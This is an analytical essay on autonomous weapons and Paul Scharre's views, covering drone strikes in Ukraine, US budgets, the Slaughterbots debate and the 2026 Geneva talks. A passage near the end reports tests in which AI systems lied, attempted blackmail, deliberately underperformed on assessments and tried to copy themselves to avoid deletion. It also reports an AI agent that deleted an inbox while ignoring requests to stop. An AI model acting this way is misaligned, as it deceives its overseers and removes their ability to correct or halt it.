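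Some leaders also seem willing to give up some control for speed. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Scharre may be right about what armies should want, but Hegseth's priorities are different.

Scharre makes a fuller case against the term "arms race" in a 2021 article. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more rival countries of roughly comparable strength whose military spending is growing unusually fast because of their rivalry. Spending normally grew about 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew more than 10%, and sometimes as much as 20% to 25%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020,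 about 0.7% of its budget. He also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

AI made up only 0.7% of the budget, so even doubling spending on it would have raised the budget by less than 1%. AI therefore could not have been causing an arms race in total spending. But the 0.7% figure doesn't show how fast AI spending was growing, which matters because the definition of an arms race Scharre gave Perry also counts a surge in one technology.

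Despite its title, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes many of the dangers people fear from an arms race. Scharre warns that countries may automate to match their rivals' speed and may cut corners on testing to field new systems first. He accepts the phrase "arms race in speed" in the biological sense, in which predators and prey keep evolving to outdo each other. He wants officials to avoid claiming that there is an AI arms race, partly because the claim could encourage countries to rush.

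### Reports from Libya and Ukraine

The first disputed report of an autonomous attack concerns March 2020, the month of the interview. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces allied with Libya's government had used drones and autonomous weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against retreating fighters that month. The panel said the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it didn't show that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone that way. The manufacturer said an operator has to order each attack.

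A more specific account appeared in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian drone manufacturer told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut two years earlier, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Castellanos-Jankiewicz identifies him as Alexander Kokhanovskyy and quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". By this account, the drones selected their own targets within an area chosen by people and killed at least two Russian soldiers.

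The story depends heavily on Kokhanovskyy. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports that his current company did not take part in the test, although he claims first-hand knowledge of it. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) adds that piloted drones sent to inspect the area afterwards found "a couple" of dead soldiers. That the autonomous drones had killed them was an inference. A Ukrainian commander quoted in the same article said his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems. The account is plausible but not yet well confirmed.

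There is more physical evidence for the strike on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation based on Ukrainian experts and officials who examined the wreckage of this drone and others. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Their small Nvidia computers contained images of the terrain and, according to the experts, code showing which kinds of targets the drones had learned to recognise. Investigators believe an operator sent the Zaporizhzhia drone to a petrol station, where it would choose a final target such as a propane tank.

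Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The evidence that Russia was testing such drones is therefore stronger than the public evidence about this particular attack. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

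Those three people were probably not the drone's target, and their deaths look like the kind of accident in Scharre's first group of worries. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* reports that the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station and that its remains killed them. Despite Sparrow's doubts, the drone was probably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, since "any propane tank here" leaves the weapon to select the particular tank.

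These reports make it hard to claim in 2026 that no one is building the weapons. Meduza also reports that Ukraine has been testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, with no known deaths from those attacks. But such weapons still seem rare. Until recently, both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only to steer a drone in the last part of its flight, after an operator had picked the target.

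Scharre's forecasts hold up fairly well, though events have moved towards the early end of them. In 2020 he thought weapons that could search an area for a type of target and attack it might be five to 15 years away. The Zaporizhzhia strike came a little over six years later. In December 2025 he thought isolated uses were likely over the next five to 10 years, with wider use perhaps 15 to 20 years away. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the first isolated use had already happened about 18 months before that second forecast, though it was not yet public.

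### What the United States is spending

The US budget request for 2027 is much larger than the sums Scharre discussed in 2020 and 2021. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", about 3.6% of a total request of $1.5 trillion. The year before, it sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225.9 million in 2026, would get up to $54.6 billion. Hegseth has announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm.

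An official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covers all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance. These figures therefore do not show how much the Pentagon plans to spend on autonomous weapons, and many of the drones will presumably have human pilots. The official also said the request brings unmanned efforts under coordinated oversight for the first time, so some of the apparent increase may come from putting existing work under a new heading.

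Congress may not provide the money either. Puresource News reports that $53 billion of the group's $54.6 billion depends on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills. In November, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress had run out of time for reconciliation and would probably approve a total closer to $1 trillion. The Senate's draft bill would save part of the wider request by moving nearly $69 billion of proposed one-time spending into the regular budget, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*.

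The difference affects whether US spending meets Wallace's threshold for an arms race. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the full request 42% above the current year's budget, far beyond that threshold. That percentage implies a current budget of about $1.06 trillion, so a final total near $1 trillion would mean little or no growth. Spending on drones and autonomy could still rise sharply, which would fit the broader definition Scharre gave Perry. But American figures alone can't establish an arms race, which also requires a rival whose spending is surging at the same time.

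## Can countries agree on limits, and would that help with later risks from AI?

Rival governments have sometimes agreed to give up a weapon that all of them could have built. In the interview, Scharre says it is too simple to argue that limits don't matter because somebody will build autonomous weapons anyway. He is also wary of people who think a ban needs only enough political will. He has noticed that people tend to think a ban would work if they consider the weapons terrible, and that it would fail if they like them. How bad the weapons are and whether a ban would work are separate questions, and somebody could easily believe a ban is feasible but the weapons aren't very important. Scharre sees the pattern as a sign of motivated reasoning on all sides.

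Scharre says arms control has had some real successes and many failures. He also asks whether success means that nobody ever uses the weapon, that most countries don't, or that nobody uses it in certain ways. The ban on poison gas failed by the first standard, because Syria's government gassed its own people during the civil war, but it succeeded by the second, because most armies have given up gas. Even a treaty that most countries keep may fail to restrain the country its rivals fear most. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

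Scharre took this further in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a CNAS report he wrote with Megan Lamberth. They write that countries are more likely to want a limit if the weapon seems horrible and has little military value. The limit is more likely to work if it draws a clear line, if countries can check on one another and if only a few of them need to cooperate. AI makes much of this harder because it is widespread, has many civilian uses and is difficult to inspect. Scharre and Lamberth still think limits may be feasible for some military uses of AI.

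The CCW's ban on lasers designed to blind people, adopted in 1995, met several of these conditions. Most people found the weapon repugnant, armies could manage without it, and the rule was easy to state. Autonomous weapons fit the conditions much less well. Armies increasingly want them, governments can't agree on what they are, and an inspector who took apart Anduril's Altius drone would not be able to tell whether a human would approve each attack.

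### The Slaughterbots dispute

Some campaigners think one kind of autonomous weapon is horrible enough to overcome these obstacles. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best known of them. He told Crowder (2017) that he had written a one-page outline for a short film, that a production company had turned it into a script, and that FLI had paid for the film. *Slaughterbots* came out in November 2017, and campaigners showed it at the CCW talks that month. In it, a company executive presents a tiny drone that recognises a face, flies up to the person's head and sets off a small explosive charge. Terrorists soon get hold of the drones and carry out mass killings.

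In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Scharre wrote that the film *Slaughterbots* "works great" as propaganda but fails miserably as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the film's drones were technically possible but called its four other assumptions questionable at best. These assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), were that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there would be no effective defence, that governments would be unable to keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists would be capable of large coordinated attacks. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones, and Scharre thought chicken wire could stop the ones in the film.

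Scharre also conceded that terrorists could already turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and he thought nobody could prevent it because the parts were too common. If so, a treaty would do little to stop a small group from building them. But it might still stop a factory from making a hundred thousand reliable ones, the outcome that most worries Russell.

Russell wrote a point-by-point reply with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre replied that they agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about politics and how institutions respond to a new technology. He told Perry much the same two years later.

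Russell put his main argument most clearly on another Future of Life Institute podcast in 2021. If a weapon needs no human to supervise each attack, the size of an attack depends only on how many weapons the attacker can buy. Somebody could order a couple of hundred thousand football-sized drones and wipe out a city or an ethnic group. Better target recognition wouldn't help, because the attacker would be aiming at civilians. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms and appeared with Russell, added that if one drone in a swarm of 10,000 misidentifies a target and shares the error, all 10,000 may act on it.

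This is a good answer to the point about chicken wire. Wire can protect a window or a checkpoint, but people in a city spend part of each day outdoors, and an attacker with enough drones can look for whoever is unprotected. Making the drones might not be very hard either. A writer for Lawfare estimated that a drone's computer, sensors and two phone cameras would fit in a package the size of a sugar cube.

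Terrorists might not choose such a weapon. A commenter on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* points out that they can already kill crowds with rifles or trucks, which take far less skill, and expects drones to be more useful for assassinations. A commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* notes that three years after the film, nobody seemed to be publicly developing these drones, and takes this as a sign that they were harder to build, or less useful, than they appeared in the film.

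The war in Ukraine has since undermined part of Scharre's case. In 2017 he doubted that governments would mass-produce small killer drones. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones. Choussat (2026) writes that fist-sized airframes and drones that can track people are already at the front, though no fully autonomous weapon yet combines them. Defences have also proved weaker than Scharre suggested. Ukraine has hung nets over many of its supply roads, which supports his idea of using chicken wire, but drones still kill many soldiers.

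The war hasn't confirmed the film, though, because states make these drones mainly for use against soldiers and vehicles, and people still pilot most of them. Scharre's forecast about terrorists and rebels has been more accurate. Soon after 13 homemade drones attacked a Russian air base in Syria, Scharre (2018) predicted larger and more autonomous attacks of this kind, but not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction". Attacks seem to have stayed below that scale so far.

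Scharre's rebuttal is mostly about terrorists, who lack factories. A government that wanted to kill part of its own population would have factories, so border controls would not keep the weapons out of its hands. Chicken wire and export controls would also do little to protect the people it attacked. In 2020 Scharre accepted that autonomous weapons could help dictators crush protests, and Russell fears a much bloodier version of the same thing.

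### The talks in Geneva

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, was the best opportunity yet to begin negotiating a treaty. The convention has 128 member states, and by the middle of the conference 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, though a dozen states preferred to finish within a year. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that all the others support.

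Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the text was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", but hardly anyone seemed to know what that meant. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a promise to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three both phrases were gone, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

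Løvold clearly wants a treaty, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker text to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, also names Israel as an opponent and notes that the conference missed a deadline set by António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

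Many governments that oppose a binding treaty think the existing laws of war are enough. One version of the Geneva drafts reflected this view, saying the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". In 2021 the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, as Russell (2022) recalls. Opponents also argue that governments could adopt a code faster than a treaty and revise it as the technology changed, that compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify, and that a country that obeyed one might end up fighting a country that didn't.

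Verification is a serious problem, because a software update could turn a legal drone into an illegal one overnight. It is a weaker objection to rules about how armies use weapons, since governments accept binding rules on artillery strikes even though nobody can inspect every strike. The argument that autonomous weapons are too far off to negotiate over no longer holds. Russell said in 2021 that Russia's ambassador had recently dismissed them as 20 or 30 years away and called the talks a waste of time.

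Campaigners were angry about the outcome. Tegmark, speaking for FLI, called it "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk because armies were already using the technology. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward". The Swiss had an interest in presenting the week as a success, but their claim has some merit, because the expert group previously had to formulate "elements of an instrument" and now has to write the instrument. That is a small gain for a week's work, and Russia or the United States can still stop the result from becoming law.

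Løvold concludes that governments serious about legal rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s, when they gave up on consensus and wrote the Ottawa Convention without the biggest military powers. That treaty changed the behaviour of many countries, but it has held up poorly among those that feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left it since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatise machines that hunt people, but would probably bind few of the armies building them.

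A company can also set limits on its own technology, as Anthropic tried to do. Its relationship with the Pentagon collapsed in early 2026 because it objected to the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, according to CNAS's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The Pentagon wanted the models without these restrictions. When the war with Iran began soon afterwards, the US military reportedly used Anthropic's technology anyway.

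In his March 2026 essay for CNAS, Scharre argues that the Pentagon should adopt AI faster, and he blames the delays on slow purchasing and military culture rather than on worries about ethics. But he also thinks armed forces will need rules for AI, mainly because they will want their weapons to work as intended. This argument may persuade generals who care little about treaties, but it covers only the dangers that armies want to avoid.

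### Practice for later agreements

Perry opened by asking how the world could deal with more advanced AI if it can't agree that AI should not decide to kill. Emilia Javorsky, who led FLI's advocacy on these weapons, said in 2021 that without such an agreement "we are completely toast" in trying to reach a good future with AI. She also thinks that limiting some uses of a technology early can help its other uses. In her view, the ban on biological weapons helped people trust biotechnology, while nuclear weapons held back peaceful nuclear power for decades.

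Scharre says the stakes with autonomous weapons "might be big, but are certainly not existential", so the exact rules may not matter much for later risks. He thinks the process of reaching agreement could matter more. Governments, scientists, armed forces and campaigners would get used to working together and would already know whom to call when a new problem arose. He calls this "institutional muscle memory". His example is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which grew out of the successful efforts to ban landmines and then cluster munitions.

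Russell's history supports this. He had spent more than a decade working on verification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and belonged to a local committee of Human Rights Watch. In February 2013 the organisation emailed him to ask him to support a new campaign against killer robots. An existing relationship therefore brought an AI researcher with arms-control experience into the debate, and he went on to make its most famous film.

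But governments, not campaigners, would have to sign an agreement on advanced AI. After twelve years of talks, American and Russian diplomats have had a lot of practice at weakening a text until it commits them to very little. Other governments may have learned that the CCW is the wrong place to seek an agreement. People can build habits of deadlock as well as cooperation, and Scharre's argument seems to depend on the talks eventually producing something. He did say in 2020 that "any kind of agreement" would help, and the mandate to keep drafting might narrowly qualify as one.

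Failure in Geneva is also weaker evidence about later risks than Perry's question suggests. Horowitz and Kahn regard autonomous weapons and the safety of the most advanced AI systems as different problems. One important difference is that an army may gain a great deal by keeping autonomous weapons while its enemy gives them up, but no government gains from an AI it can't control. Rivals might therefore find it easier to agree on preventing a loss of control, provided each believes the danger is real. If each thinks only the other side will lose control of its AI, agreement will be no easier than it was in Geneva.

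### Scharre on existential risk

When Perry asks whether AI could become an existential risk, Scharre says it is a concern, though he rarely hears about it in Washington. He expects systems much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, and he fears that people will keep dismissing them as not truly intelligent because they don't think the way humans do. He thinks people pay too much attention to machines that resemble humans, and he isn't worried that an AI will become self-aware.

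His example was advanced malware. A virus has no goal in the human sense, but it spreads because it is good at copying itself. An AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and adapt might survive on the internet and do great harm without having anything people would recognise as a goal. Scharre stressed that this was not possible in 2020. But he saw a warning in how far simple methods had come with enough data and computing power. AI systems had taught themselves to play complicated strategy games such as StarCraft and Dota 2.

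In his March 2026 CNAS essay, Scharre raises a more immediate worry. He warns that the most capable AI systems might secretly work against their users or developers to pursue their own goals, which researchers call scheming. In tests, AI systems had lied, tried to blackmail people, deliberately done badly on assessments and tried to secretly copy themselves to avoid deletion. Scharre calls this "a new kind of insider threat" for armed forces and says they will need new ways to detect it. He also mentions an ordinary failure of control, in which an AI agent rapidly deleted the inbox of a safety researcher at Meta and ignored her requests to stop.

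Scharre was right to expect trouble from systems that copy themselves, but much of this behaviour is less alien than he predicted. The models lie and blackmail as people do, perhaps because they learned from human writing. Comparing them to disloyal insiders is useful because it encourages armies to limit what any system can reach and to keep watching it after approving it. But the comparison may understate the problem, because a traitor is usually one person, whereas an army might run thousands of copies of the same model, all with the same fault.

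Scharre makes one exception to his view that autonomous weapons are not an existential risk. In 2020 he told Perry that giving machines a part in decisions to launch nuclear weapons would be "basically nuts", though he doubted that this was a realistic prospect. He still called on nuclear powers in 2025 to keep humans in control of launch decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China cannot inspect each other's command systems to check, and Russia has made no such agreement with them. But the rule is easy to state, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none of them wants a software fault to start a nuclear war.
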